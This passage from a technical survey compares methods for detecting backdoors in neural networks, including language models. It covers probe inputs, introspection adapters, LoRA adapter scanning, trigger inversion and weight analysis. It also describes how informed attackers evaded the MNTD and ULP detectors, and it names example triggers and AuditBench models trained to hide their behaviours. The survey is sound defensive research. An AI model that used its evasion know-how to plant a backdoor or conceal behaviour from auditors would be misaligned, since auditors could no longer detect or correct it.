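For a harmless prompt, $q(p)$ is close to zero. If it is one in a thousand, ten attempts have about a 1% chance of setting off the backdoor, and if the model always returns the same reply, nine of the ten are redundant. Repetition worked only for the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which set off the backdoor in Mistral all ten times, presumably because it resembles the poisoned prompts.

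A loop changes the input at every step, so it has a chance of reaching the trigger, but the method assumes that the input moves towards it. The transcripts suggest that this happened because the loop puts the model's own text where a user's message belongs, which leads the model to write like a user. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of the user messages were triggers. A Mistral chain that began with a question about making coffee eventually produced a request for an API key, which set off the backdoor.

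Hasan and Hossain point out that realistic attacks poison 1–3% of the data and that they did not test such rates. With so few triggers among the messages, the loop might rarely produce one. The loop also requires a way to recognise the malicious reply.

The suspect model generates these queries during the test, whereas probe inputs are optimised beforehand over a population of models. This method therefore needs no training models, but it cannot learn from known backdoors.

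### One learned adapter for many models

The closest relative of ULPs for language models changes the network rather than the input. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a single adapter that, when attached to a fine-tuned model, makes it describe its hidden behaviour in words. The objective has a familiar shape:

$$\min_{A}\ -\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}\big(y_{i,k} \mid x_{i,k}\big)$$

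Here $M$ is the base model, $\Delta_i$ is the frozen adapter that gives training model $i$ its behaviour, and $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter. The question $x_{i,k}$ is general, such as whether the model does anything unusual for certain prompts, and $y_{i,k}$ is a correct description of the behaviour. Training updates only the shared adapter $A$. As with ULPs, one learned object has to work across a collection of frozen models, but the model's own description of its behaviour replaces the meta-classifier. A second training stage rewards accurate descriptions over false ones.

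Shenoy and colleagues built 682 models to train the adapter, mostly from a base model with 70 billion weights. Of the 682, 100 had backdoors. They then tested the adapter on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An automated investigator with access to the adapter included the right behaviour in its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

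Descriptions were more often correct when the training collection covered more categories of behaviour. On a smaller base model, the rate of correct descriptions for new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On the AuditBench models, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving.

The adapter often reports behaviours that a model does not have, usually ones from its own training collection. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried it on seven other hidden behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100% depending on the behaviour, and where it was near zero, more than 95% of the reports named a wrong behaviour. Their own method detected all seven, but it needs each suspect model's fine-tuning data to train a new adapter, and a defender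 who has downloaded a model rarely has that data.

Shenoy and colleagues trained a single vector, instead of a full adapter, and added it to the activations at one layer of a model with 14 billion weights. This alone raised the rate of correct reports by a factor of about 2.4. The vector is similar to an embedding-space probe, since gradient descent tunes it over many models at once. The result suggests that a tuned prompt might also draw out some of the information, though they did not test one.

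### Fixed prompts for small adapters

People share many LoRA adapters on public repositories, and the number of methods for detecting backdoors in them has grown. The method in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) is the closest to a probe test. The adapters turned a small language model into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or harmless, and the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made it label any attack harmless. Lelle put a fixed set of phrases in front of known attacks and measured how often each phrase changed the label.

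On the 34 adapters used to set the thresholds, two statistics from these measurements gave an AUC of 1.000 when some phrases shared tokens with the trigger, and about 0.92 when none did. The backdoor also responded to other RFC numbers (96% of the time on average), but much less often to similar references to other standards (17%). On another base model, it responded to almost any phrase that began with "per". With a trigger made of common words, one of the two statistics failed entirely. These results fit the idea that probes work partly by containing pieces of triggers, and a defender who picks phrases by hand has to guess the right pieces. Lelle did not try tuning the phrases over the adapters, which would be the obvious next step.

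Most other detectors for adapters examine the weights. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a detector of this kind and PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters, on which *Z-PEFT* (2026) trains a newer detector. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers and reports 100% accuracy on three model families. However, weight statistics do not always work across base models. One that separated Lelle's adapters perfectly fell to an AUC of 0.65 on a larger base model, where the thresholds for the phrase test still worked.

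Running a few fixed probes on thousands of adapters takes little computation. With a base model of 3 billion weights, running ten prompts of 50 tokens on each of 10,000 adapters takes about five minutes of computation on the card assumed above, plus the time to load the adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consider running test inputs impractical for screening thousands of adapters with unknown triggers, which is true of searching for each trigger but not of running a few fixed probes.

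An experiment with tuned probes therefore already has a set of models to train on. ToxScreen offers another, with about 800 backdoored models and matching clean ones. Some of its backdoored models also became easy to jailbreak in general, and a shared probe could pick up a broad side effect like this. But ToxScreen has only a handful of trigger types, such as the token "pls", so a valid test would have to hold out whole types from training. Otherwise, the probes might just learn the triggers.

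## How well do the probes hold up against an informed attacker?

In most of the tests so far, the attacker did not account for the detector. A real attacker may know how probe inputs work, and may even have a copy of them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and listed the lack of tests against such attackers among the field's main gaps. The original papers on ULPs and MNTD each include such a test, and the attacker evaded detection in both.

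### When the attacker has the patterns and the classifier

Kolouri and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the ULPs and to the classifier that processes the responses, and the attacker's poisoned networks bypassed the detector. The researchers found this unsurprising and described such access as often impractical.

Xu and colleagues tested the standard version of MNTD in the same way, with an attacker who knew the tuned queries and every weight of the meta-classifier. The attacker's networks always evaded detection. They lost almost no accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the trigger worked nearly as often as before.

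This is partly because MNTD's ten queries return only 100 numbers from a digit classifier with about 281,000 parameters. An attacker who knows which 100 outputs matter has to make only those look clean, and can leave the network's behaviour on all other inputs unchanged. The proof that no finite set of probes can identify every ReLU network also relies on the fact that a network's outputs on the probes don't determine its behaviour on other inputs.

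### Do the evading networks still stand out?

When Kolouri and colleagues plotted the responses of clean, ordinary poisoned and evading networks to ten ULPs, the three kinds formed separate groups. They infer that changes such as a more complex classifier or more varied training models could harden the detector, but they leave this to future work.

A poisoned network can evade a classifier even when its responses to the probes differ from those of clean networks. Suppose, for example, that two numbers summarize each network's responses. Clean networks are near (0, 0), ordinary poisoned ones near (4, 0) and evading ones near (0, 3). A classifier trained only on the first two groups relies on the first number, so it classifies the evading networks as clean. If it were also trained on evading networks, it could learn to use the second number.

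There are reasons to doubt that this would harden the detector for long:

- **The plot may exaggerate the gap.** It shows the responses along directions chosen to separate the three groups. Ten patterns give 100 logits on a ten-class task, and with that many dimensions a linear rule can almost always split up to 101 networks perfectly, however one labels them. Kolouri and colleagues do not say how many networks they plotted, or whether they chose the directions on other networks.
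- **The defender needs examples.** The second number is useful only to a defender who already has networks that evade in the same way.
- **The attacker can respond.** An attacker who obtains the improved classifier can adapt to that one too.

A more complex classifier is also unlikely to be enough by itself. The informed attacker evaded MNTD's meta-classifier every time, even though it has two layers and the ULP classifier has only one. The separate groups show only that one particular attack left a trace in the responses, not that a hardened detector would keep finding such traces.

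### MNTD-robust

Xu and colleagues took a different approach and made part of the detector unpredictable. Their modified version, MNTD-robust, works as follows:

1. Draw every weight of the meta-classifier at random from a normal distribution.
2. Freeze the meta-classifier, so that it never trains.
3. Tune only the queries on the usual clean and poisoned training models, until the random meta-classifier gives poisoned models high scores and clean ones low scores.
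4. Feed the tuned queries to the suspect network and score its outputs with the same random meta-classifier.
5. For the next check, draw new weights and tune new queries.

Redrawing is cheap because the training models, which take up nearly all the computing time, stay the same.

The attacker in this test knew the whole procedure but not which meta-classifier the defender had randomly drawn. The best the attacker could do was draw another one, tune queries for it, and build networks that evaded it. The table gives the AUC of MNTD-robust against ordinary attackers and against this informed one.

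| Task | Trigger | Ordinary attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Patch | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Blended | 0.995 | 0.819 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Patch | 0.970 | 0.948 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Blended | 0.844 | 0.756 |
| Speech commands | Short segment | 0.966 | 0.889 |
| Speech commands | Blended | 0.919 | 0.905 |
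| Electricity records | Short segment | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Electricity records | Blended | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | One or two added words | 0.968 | 0.948 |

The average AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.89. That is still far better than the standard version, which the informed attacker always evaded. But by the bell-curve conversion used earlier, the drop means catching about 54% of poisoned networks instead of about 80%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, the worst case, the share caught is about 25%.

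All nine figures fall under attack when the two columns are compared, although Xu and colleagues write that detection sometimes improves. Their claim does hold if the baseline is the standard version's results with ordinary attackers, which were 0.92 for patches on CIFAR-10 and 0.89 for film reviews.

The drop between the two columns suggests that queries tuned on the same training models pick up some of the same signs of poisoning, even when they are used with different meta-classifiers. If different random draws led to unrelated tests, evading one would not help against another, and the two columns would be about the same. Xu and colleagues tried only one kind of informed attack, so a more determined attacker might push the AUC lower.

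### What has to stay secret

The random weights work like a cryptographic key. The method can be public, but the attacker must not learn the weights or their queries before the suspect network is final. Xu and colleagues also suggest keeping the parameters of the standard version secret, but a single leak would defeat that detector until the defender replaced it. With MNTD-robust, a leak affects only the checks that use the same random weights.

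A defender can use one draw of probes for a whole batch of networks. This saves time but gives attackers more chances to learn about the draw. If a marketplace kept the same draw for months and told sellers the score of each submission, a seller could submit many variants and learn which ones looked clean. The marketplace would reduce this risk by redrawing the probes often and reporting only a pass or fail verdict.

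The probes are harder to keep secret when the suspect network runs on someone else's computer. A customer who tests a model through an online service has to send the probes to the service's operator, who may be the party under suspicion. A defender who has a copy of the network can run the test without revealing the probes to anyone.

Averaging the scores from several random draws on the same network might help, since a network that evades one draw may not evade another. Tuning takes about two minutes on MNIST, so ten draws would take about 20. Xu and colleagues do not report testing this approach.

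### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A larger contest between attackers and detectors took place in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and results. MNTD was one of the baselines teams had to beat. Three of its inventors co-wrote the report, so a careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain MNTD's scores.

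The competition had several parts, three of which bear on detection:

- **Detection.** The organisers built 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with backdoors meant to be harder to detect than standard ones. The triggers were patches and blended patterns, and the tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and traffic signs. Teams received a third of the networks with labels and had to classify the rest.
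- **Evasion.** Each team submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers whose triggers had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers scored them with three detectors, one of which was MNTD, and the team with the lowest detection score won.
- **Final round.** The organisers used one of the best evasion methods to make a new set of 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them backdoored, and teams competed to detect them.

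The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) barred teams from training extra networks from scratch, so that teams with more computing power would have no advantage. The rules also banned using clues left in the files by accident, but allowed anything derived from a network's trained parameters. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries.

The table compares the leading teams with MNTD and two other baselines, Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search each suspect network for a trigger.

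| Detector | AUC in the detection track | AUC in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| First-placed team | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| Third-placed team | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |

MNTD scored 0.634, which is above chance, but by the same conversion it would catch only about 12% of the backdoored networks at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the final round, it did no better than guessing. It averaged 0.97 on ordinary attacks in the original paper.

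The scores may be lower partly because there were fewer networks to train on. The detection track provided 250 labelled networks for each task, whereas MNTD normally trains on 4,096. But Xu and colleagues got good results with 256 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the harder backdoors probably caused most of the drop.

In the evasion track, the organisers retrained MNTD on each team's own submission. They split the 200 backdoored networks and 200 clean ones into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so MNTD had 160 training examples of each kind. It still performed at chance level against the winning teams' networks. Mazeika and colleagues believe nobody had completely fooled MNTD under such conditions before.

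This result counts against Kolouri and colleagues' hope of hardening the detector. The networks that evaded their detector still gave distinctive responses, which suggested that a defender with examples could learn to recognise them. In the competition, MNTD was given such examples and could tune its queries to them, but it still learned nothing useful. The two experiments used different detectors and different attacks, so hardening may work against some attacks but not others.

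The evasion track's scoring was also flawed. The other two detectors used fixed rules, and teams could improve their score by pushing a detector's AUC below 0.5. An AUC of 0.2 doesn't protect an attacker, because a defender who reverses the detector's verdicts gets 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that, even allowing for this, the winning networks were harder to detect than the organisers' own.

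### What the winning detectors measured

None of the winning methods that Mazeika and colleagues describe used probe inputs. The most successful ones read the networks' parameters directly.

The Exness team won the detection track. It computed simple summary statistics of the parameters in each layer and trained simple regression models on the combined list. This worked well on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The team also used trigger inversion, possibly for the traffic-sign networks, which were vision transformers. The IUB team, joint first in the final round, treated the parameters as a long sequence and classified it with a deep network of the kind used for time series.

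Like MNTD, these detectors are meta-classifiers trained on labelled clean and poisoned networks, but they take a network's parameters as input instead of its responses to queries. This suggests that the harder backdoors had removed the evidence from the responses to MNTD's queries but left plenty of it in the parameters.

Huster and colleagues later tested an even simpler detector, a linear classifier that takes individual weights as input, on the labelled networks from the detection track. When they sorted the weights within each layer by size, its AUC was 0.87 on MNIST, 0.90 on traffic signs and 1.0 on both CIFAR tasks. Without sorting, the AUC was still 1.0 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.71 on CIFAR-10, 0.54 on MNIST and 0.44 on traffic signs. Sorting removes the arbitrary order of the neurons but keeps the distribution of weight values, which evidently contained a trace of the backdoor.

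Two features of the competition favoured these methods. In the detection track, the labelled and test networks were produced the same way, but a defender rarely has examples of the attacker's method. Huster and colleagues' detector dropped to between 0.51 and 0.56 in a TrojAI round where the test networks had different triggers from the training networks. In the evasion track, none of the three scoring detectors read the parameters, so teams had no reason to hide traces there. The results therefore do not show that parameter-based detectors would withstand an attacker who prepared for them. Such detectors also need the network's weights, which a customer of an online service does not have.

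### Why evading one detector does not make a backdoor undetectable

A detector compares clean and poisoned networks on certain measurements. An attacker who knows those measurements can remove the differences in them, but the networks must still differ in other ways for the trigger to work. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeBackdoor* that a backdoored network by definition has some trigger with a high success rate, and a search may find it.

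In the competition, the side that moved last won. The evasion teams knew which detectors they had to beat, and they made MNTD do no better than guessing. The detection teams then received networks made with one of those evasion methods and separated them perfectly from clean ones in a round that lasted about four days. Outside a competition, the attacker can often move last, because they can study a published detector before finishing the network. MNTD-robust lets the defender move last by completing the detector after the suspect network arrives.

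Yu and colleagues tested HTell, which feeds random vectors into a network's last layers, on 88 networks backdoored with two kinds of patch attack designed to escape detection. One of these attacks, LOTUS, had often evaded ULPs and MNTD. HTell detected 87 of them, identified the right target class each time, and wrongly flagged three of 88 clean networks. But neither attack was designed to evade HTell specifically, and HTell misses most backdoors when the attacker leaves the last layers unchanged.

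*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can find by querying the model.

Later work narrows the implications of this limit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a network only through the labels of poisoned training data, as most in this literature do. If training can teach a network the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, a defender can learn the same rule by the same procedure. The defender needs the network's weights and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used. Kaneko stresses that this result concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. It gives no guarantee to a tester who has a handful of probe inputs and no triggers.

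*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor, or correct the network's answer on a given input, without first detecting the backdoor. The method for removing all backdoors at once works only if the correct answers approximately follow a rule with a particular mathematical structure. It doesn't need access to the network's weights, so it suits the same users as probe inputs.

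## How do probe inputs compare with other ways of scanning a model?

A defender using universal litmus patterns (ULPs) or MNTD optimises a few probe inputs once and reuses them on every suspect model, while trigger inversion runs a new optimisation for each model to search for a possible trigger. Other scanners change an input one pixel at a time, or analyse the weights without running any input.

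Probe inputs and trigger inversion also require different knowledge of the attack. Popovic and colleagues note that a defender can define an attack either by examples or by a description. Probe inputs need examples, which are poisoned models used for training, whereas trigger inversion needs a description, such as "a small patch that sends every image to one class", to determine where to search. A probe test may therefore miss a backdoor that is too unlike its examples, and inversion may miss one that does not fit the description.

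### Neural Cleanse step by step

The standard example of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a network with an all-to-one backdoor, a small patch is enough to move images of every class to the target class, but moving them to any other class takes a much larger change. The method works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of clean images.
2. Pick a class $t$ and suppose that it is the target.
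3. Stamp the images with one mask $m$ and one pattern $p$. Use gradient descent to adjust both until the network assigns the stamped images to $t$, while keeping the mask small.
4. Repeat the search for every other class.
5. Compare the mask sizes. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the rest, flag the network, name that class as the target, and return its mask and pattern as the candidate trigger.

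The search for class $t$ minimises

$$\sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first part is the cross-entropy loss for class $t$, and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. This objective sums over images for a single network, whereas the objective for ULPs sums over networks.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 62, 58, 71, 66, 9, 60, 69, 64, 73 and 57. The median size is 63, and the median distance from it is 5.5. The fifth mask is 54 below the median, almost ten times the median distance. Every other mask is less than twice the median distance away, so the fifth class is the suspected target.

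Xu and colleagues list cases in which Neural Cleanse's comparison of masks across classes fails. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger sends inputs from each class to a different class, so no class has a shortcut from all the others. A network with two classes has too few masks for one to be an outlier. Neural Cleanse also does poorly with large triggers.

Searching for a trigger takes more computation when the backdoor is source-specific, because the defender does not know which class the trigger works on and may have to search every pair of source and target classes. There are 90 such pairs for ten classes and 1,806 for 43 kinds of traffic sign.

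### How fair were the comparisons with ULPs and MNTD?

Kolouri and colleagues compared ULPs with a simplified version of Neural Cleanse. They assumed the defender knows the size of the trigger, so they dropped the penalty on the mask. Their version searches every pair of source and target classes and uses the loss of the most successful pair as the network's score.

This baseline had an AUC of 0.94 on MNIST, 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on VGG-type traffic-sign classifiers. Ten ULPs reached 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. Knowing the trigger's size should have helped the baseline, but it lacked the original method's comparison between classes, which adjusts for networks that are easy to fool in general. The results therefore do not show how well the original method would have done.

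Xu and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse for their own tests. On MNIST and speech commands, it had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.97. On CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.54 for patches and 0.57 for blended triggers, compared with 0.92 and 0.95 for MNTD. As expected, Neural Cleanse was close to chance against all-to-all attacks on the two image datasets.

Other researchers got very different results from Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 patch attacks. Popovic and colleagues list a detection rate of 90% with no false alarms for all-to-one attacks, but 7% for source-specific ones. Yang and colleagues report 90% for all-to-one attacks and 94% for source-specific ones, with false alarms on 28% of clean networks. Some of the gap probably comes from the alarm threshold, since Popovic and colleagues list results with false alarms held to about 5% or less. The architectures and poisoning rates also differed.

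The same problem affects other detectors. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, presented a detector that needs no clean images and reported an average AUC of 0.99. In the list by Popovic and colleagues, that detector finds none of the patch backdoors in one set of CIFAR-10 networks. A large lead over a baseline is therefore weak evidence that a method is better in general, especially when its inventors ran the comparison.

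### One-pixel signatures

One alternative keeps the trained meta-classifier but replaces the tuned inputs with an exhaustive search. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, start from a black image and change one pixel at a time. For each pixel they try 256 brightness values and record the highest probability that the network gives to each class:

$$S_k(i,j) = \max_{v}\; p_f\big(y = k \mid I_{i,j,v}\big)$$

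Here $I_{i,j,v}$ is the black image with the pixel at $(i,j)$ set to $v$. This gives one map per class, with one entry per pixel. A convolutional network then uses the stack of maps to classify the scanned model as clean or backdoored.

A backdoored network tends to react more strongly to single pixels, so its maps have higher peaks. For traffic-sign classifiers, the highest value in the average map was 0.03 for clean networks and 0.08 for backdoored ones.

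The signature uses the same images for every suspect model, so it is effectively a large set of untuned probe inputs. For a digit classifier that takes 28×28-pixel images, it requires $28 \times 28 \times 256 = 200{,}704$ inputs, about 20,000 times as many as MNTD's ten queries. However, the defender doesn't have to tune the inputs and needs only the suspect model's output probabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained their detector on 300 clean and 300 backdoored networks per dataset, using random patches as triggers. They tested it on the same number of new networks, with pictures of clothing as triggers. For ImageNet, they used 100 clean and 100 backdoored networks, each with ten classes.

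| Networks | Correctly classified by one-pixel signature | Correctly classified by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 60.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| Traffic signs | 88.5% | 60.7% |
| ImageNet subset | 88.7% | 54.4% |

The detector's accuracy on MNIST fell to between 77% and 85% when its training did not include the test architecture. In a test with all-to-all attacks, it classified more than 95% of networks correctly.

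Huang and colleagues also tried treating each class's map as a separate training example. On traffic signs, training on 15 networks of each kind then worked as well as training on 300 had before. This change could also help with a limitation of ULPs and MNTD, whose meta-classifiers accept only a fixed number of classes. A single map has the same size however many classes the network has, so one detector might work for tasks with different class lists, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

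### Reading the weights

Weight analysis doesn't require choosing inputs. Yu and colleagues built DFBScanner, which analyzes only the final layer. It scores how unusual each class's weights and offset are in several respects, then compares the scores with those expected of a clean network. If they deviate too far, it flags the network and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

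A final layer that turns 512 features into ten logits has only 5,130 parameters. Checking it takes about one millisecond on an ordinary processor, regardless of the number of classes. On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored networks, this check had a detection rate of 97.17%, compared with less than 64.1% for the other detectors that need no data.

DFBScanner would miss a backdoor that leaves the final layer unchanged, because the clean and poisoned networks would get the same score. Probe inputs could still detect such a backdoor if it changed the network's response to them.

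### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Maximum-margin detection assumes less about the trigger than inversion does. For each class, it searches for an input that maximizes the class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class, whether or not that input looks like a trigger. A backdoor's target class tends to reach an unusually large lead.

A class with very distinctive ordinary features can reach a large lead too. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for resembling clean images of the class:

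$$\min_z\; -\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

Here $g_t(z)$ is the logit of class $t$, and $C_t(z)$ measures how similar the input's internal features are to those of the clean images. The defender needs about ten clean images per class.

The table shows results for source-specific attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class. Each result comes from five runs on each of ten networks. The percentage after a trigger is the share of all training images that carry both that trigger and a false label.

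| Networks | Neural Cleanse | Maximum margin | Maximum margin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly passed | 72% | 86% | 96% |
| Patch, 0.1% | 94% | 66% | 96% |
| Patch, 0.1%, plus correctly labelled stamped images of other classes | 48% | 40% | 70% |
| Input-specific trigger, 3% | 28% | 10% | 48% |
| Warp, 5% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The penalty improves detection in every row, but most warped triggers still go undetected. Yang and colleagues chose the lowest poisoning rates at which each attack worked. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images. Neither ULPs nor MNTD was originally tested at rates that low, so their higher scores don't show that they would do better here.

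*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies trigger inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the paper's scenario, a provider adapts CLIP to a customer's task by training only a small added network, which can contain a backdoor. For each class, the detector searches for a faint change to the whole image that makes the model assign 1,000 unrelated images to that class. It flags the model if such a change is unusually easy to find for one class.

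The detector classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973 compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. It missed two of the 40 backdoored models and raised a false alarm on one of the ten clean models. Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse, but the researchers always included the true target among those 50. A defender who has to scan 1,000 classes would need up to 20 times as long.

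Jindal and colleagues group ULPs with methods that examine CLIP's encoders, which this attack leaves unchanged. This seems mistaken because ULPs use the final class scores, which the added network affects. Jindal and colleagues did not test ULPs, so it is unknown whether probe inputs would detect these backdoors.

They also showed that a recovered trigger can be used to repair backdoored models. They stamped it on correctly labelled images and briefly trained the models on them. The real trigger's average success rate fell from 84% to 6%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. A probe test doesn't recover a trigger, so a defender can't use it for this kind of repair.

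Inversion normally needs gradients, but DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, uses only the network's outputs, like a probe test. The defender chooses a type of trigger, such as a patch or a warp. The search starts from a random example of that type and changes it in small random steps. It keeps changes that bring more images closer to the target class, and early on it sometimes accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. DeBackdoor flags the network if it finds a trigger that succeeds more than 95% of the time.

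On CIFAR-10, DeBackdoor found every all-to-one patch backdoor, with a false-alarm rate of 0%, and 88% of source-specific ones, with a rate of 4%. A search typically takes 10,000 steps with 32 images each, or 320,000 queries per class, while MNTD needs only ten queries for the whole network. This makes DeBackdoor expensive to run on an online service that charges by the query.

### What each method needs

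| Method | Poisoned training models | Clean data | Access to the suspect | Time per suspect | Names the target class | Recovers a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULPs | Hundreds | To build the training models | Outputs | About 20 ms for traffic signs | No | No |
| MNTD | 2,048 as standard | Small set, to build the training models | Outputs | 2.6 ms for digits | No | No |
| One-pixel signature | 15 to 300 | To build the training models | Outputs | About 200,000 queries for digits | No | No |
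| Neural Cleanse | None | Small set | Gradients | 57 seconds for digits, over 8 days for 250 classes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum margin with penalty | None | About ten images per class | Gradients | Slightly longer than without the penalty | Yes | No |
| CLIP-Inspector | None | 1,000 unlabelled, unrelated images | Gradients | Under an hour for 50 classes | Yes | Yes |
| DeBackdoor | None | About 32 images | Outputs | 3 to 11 minutes for ten classes and a patch trigger | Yes | Yes |
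| DFBScanner | Useful for choosing its measurements | None | Final-layer weights | About 1 ms | Yes | No |

The times come from different hardware and networks, so only large differences mean anything.

Published comparisons disagree about whether ULPs need data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list them as needing no clean validation images, while Popovic and colleagues class them as unsuitable for a defender with little data. Each is right about one stage of the method. Scanning a suspect model with finished patterns requires no images, but making the patterns requires data to train the networks they are optimised on.

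### When does the preparation pay off?

Kolouri and colleagues report that checking a traffic-sign network took about 20 milliseconds with ULPs and 30 minutes with their version of Neural Cleanse, or about 90,000 times as long. They did not run the baseline on Tiny-ImageNet because it required too much computation. That dataset has 200 classes, which gives 39,800 ordered pairs of classes to search. Even at the traffic-sign rate of about one second per pair, one network would take 11 hours and their 1,000 test networks more than a year.

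The factor of 90,000 leaves out the preparation. Xu and colleagues give enough detail to include it for MNTD on MNIST, where training one network takes about 12 seconds and the tuning takes 125 seconds:

$$4{,}096 \times 12 + 125 = 49{,}277 \text{ seconds}$$

Neural Cleanse took 57.21 seconds per network on the same graphics card. MNTD's preparation takes 49,277 seconds, as long as $49{,}277 / 57.21 \approx 861$ Neural Cleanse scans, so MNTD saves time only from about the 862nd suspect network on. Including the 512 extra networks that the defender uses for validation raises the figure to 969. A defender who accepts somewhat weaker detection can use only 256 training models, which lowers the figure to about 56.

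Neural Cleanse would be faster for a customer checking one digit classifier, while MNTD would be faster for a marketplace that receives thousands of networks for the same task. The choice also depends on the number of classes. Yu and colleagues put the time for a Neural Cleanse scan of a 250-class network at more than eight days. If training one such network took an hour, training the 4,096 that MNTD needs would take 171 days, the time of only about 21 scans.

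Probe inputs are no faster than weight analysis. DFBScanner, which analyzes weights, is just as fast and does not need thousands of new networks for each task. The case for probes is stronger when the defender cannot see the suspect model's weights.

### How many alarms are real?

When backdoors are rare, even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. HTell, which feeds random vectors into a network's last layers, found 99.03% of poisoned models and flagged 2.11% of clean ones in its main test. In a repository of 100,000 models, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag about 99 poisoned models and 2,108 clean ones, so about 4.5% of its alarms would be real. With DFBScanner's lower false-alarm rate of 0.95%, the share would be 9.3%. MNTD's average AUC of 0.97 corresponds to catching about 85% of poisoned models at a 5% false-alarm rate, if the scores follow bell curves, and 1.7% of its alarms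 would be real.

HTell's false-alarm rate of 2.11% comes from nine errors among 426 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.1% and 4.0%. Across that range, about 2% to 8% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

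Running a second test on the flagged models can raise the share of alarms that are real. If the models were digit classifiers, Neural Cleanse would take 66 days to check all 100,000, but only 35 hours to check the 2,207 that HTell flagged. If the second test caught 90% of the poisoned models in that group and cleared 95% of the clean ones, about 89 real alarms and 105 false ones would be left, so 46% would be real. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. The share will be lower if some clean models have a real weakness that sets off both.

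### TrojAI's conclusions and natural backdoors

The US research programme TrojAI compared scanners on a larger scale. IARPA announced it in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as finding them. The tasks covered images, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity.

In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues identify two main detection strategies, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models, if the defender has reference models for comparison. It gets much worse on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion takes more computation, but they call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

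The TrojAI report has a chapter on each of the two strategies, weight analysis and trigger inversion, but no chapter or section on probe inputs. Its section on linear probing covers an unrelated technique. TrojAI's conclusions therefore do not directly support probe inputs, though the omission does not show that probe inputs failed in the programme.

The natural backdoors that TrojAI found, trigger-like weaknesses that arise without an attacker, are a particular problem for inversion because it searches for exactly this kind of weakness. Popovic and colleagues saw this with DeBackdoor, whose AUC for patch triggers was 1.0 on other datasets but 0.9 on digit classifiers. The patches could cover up to 10×10 pixels of a 28×28 image, enough to redraw the digit. On clean networks, the search usually put its patch in the middle of the image, where the digit is. When DeBackdoor identified the wrong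 target class for a backdoored network, that class was always 8, because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

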